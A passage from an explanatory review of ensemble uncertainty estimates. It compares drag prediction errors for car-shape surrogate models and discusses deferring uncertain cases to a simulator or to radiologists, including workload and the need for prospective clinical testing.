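Engineers most want to predict drag, the total air resistance, and the ensemble was less useful for this. Its drag error on fastbacks was 5.7%, compared with 4.4% for the single network, which was one of its members. Drag is a weighted sum of the pressure and friction values, so by Jensen's inequality the ensemble's error cannot exceed the average error of its members, and this member must have been better than average. On estate cars, both had errors of almost 10%. Neither the ensemble nor the other methods consistently identified the cars with large drag errors.

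An ensemble makes it possible to estimate drag uncertainty properly, because each member predicts a whole surface, from which one drag value can be calculated. The spread of those values was 15 to 22 times as large as an estimate that treated errors at different points as independent. That estimate was too small because errors at neighbouring points tend to have the same sign, so they cancel less in a sum than independent errors would.

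Tangsali and colleagues also simulated deferral by sending the cars with the most uncertain predictions back to the simulator. This lowered the pressure error among the remaining cars only modestly. Deferral is easier to evaluate here than in medicine because the simulator's output is the standard of correctness. Rerunning a car through the simulator eliminates the surrogate's error for that car and takes a known amount of computation.

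### What happens after a referral

Radiologists can also be wrong, and Sadib and colleagues had no record of what radiologists would have concluded about the referred images. They rightly counted referrals as unresolved, but this leaves open whether the policy would have caught more cancers than radiologists working without it. They also did not measure workload. If the 80% policy behaved as it did on TN3K, a new clinic with 100 scans a day would send 63 to a radiologist instead of 31. A radiologist with twice as many referrals may read each one less carefully.

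A prospective study could measure these effects by running the ensemble alongside normal care and following every patient to a diagnosis. It could also use local scans to set the thresholds. Sadib and colleagues call for such local calibration and for prospective tests before any clinical use.
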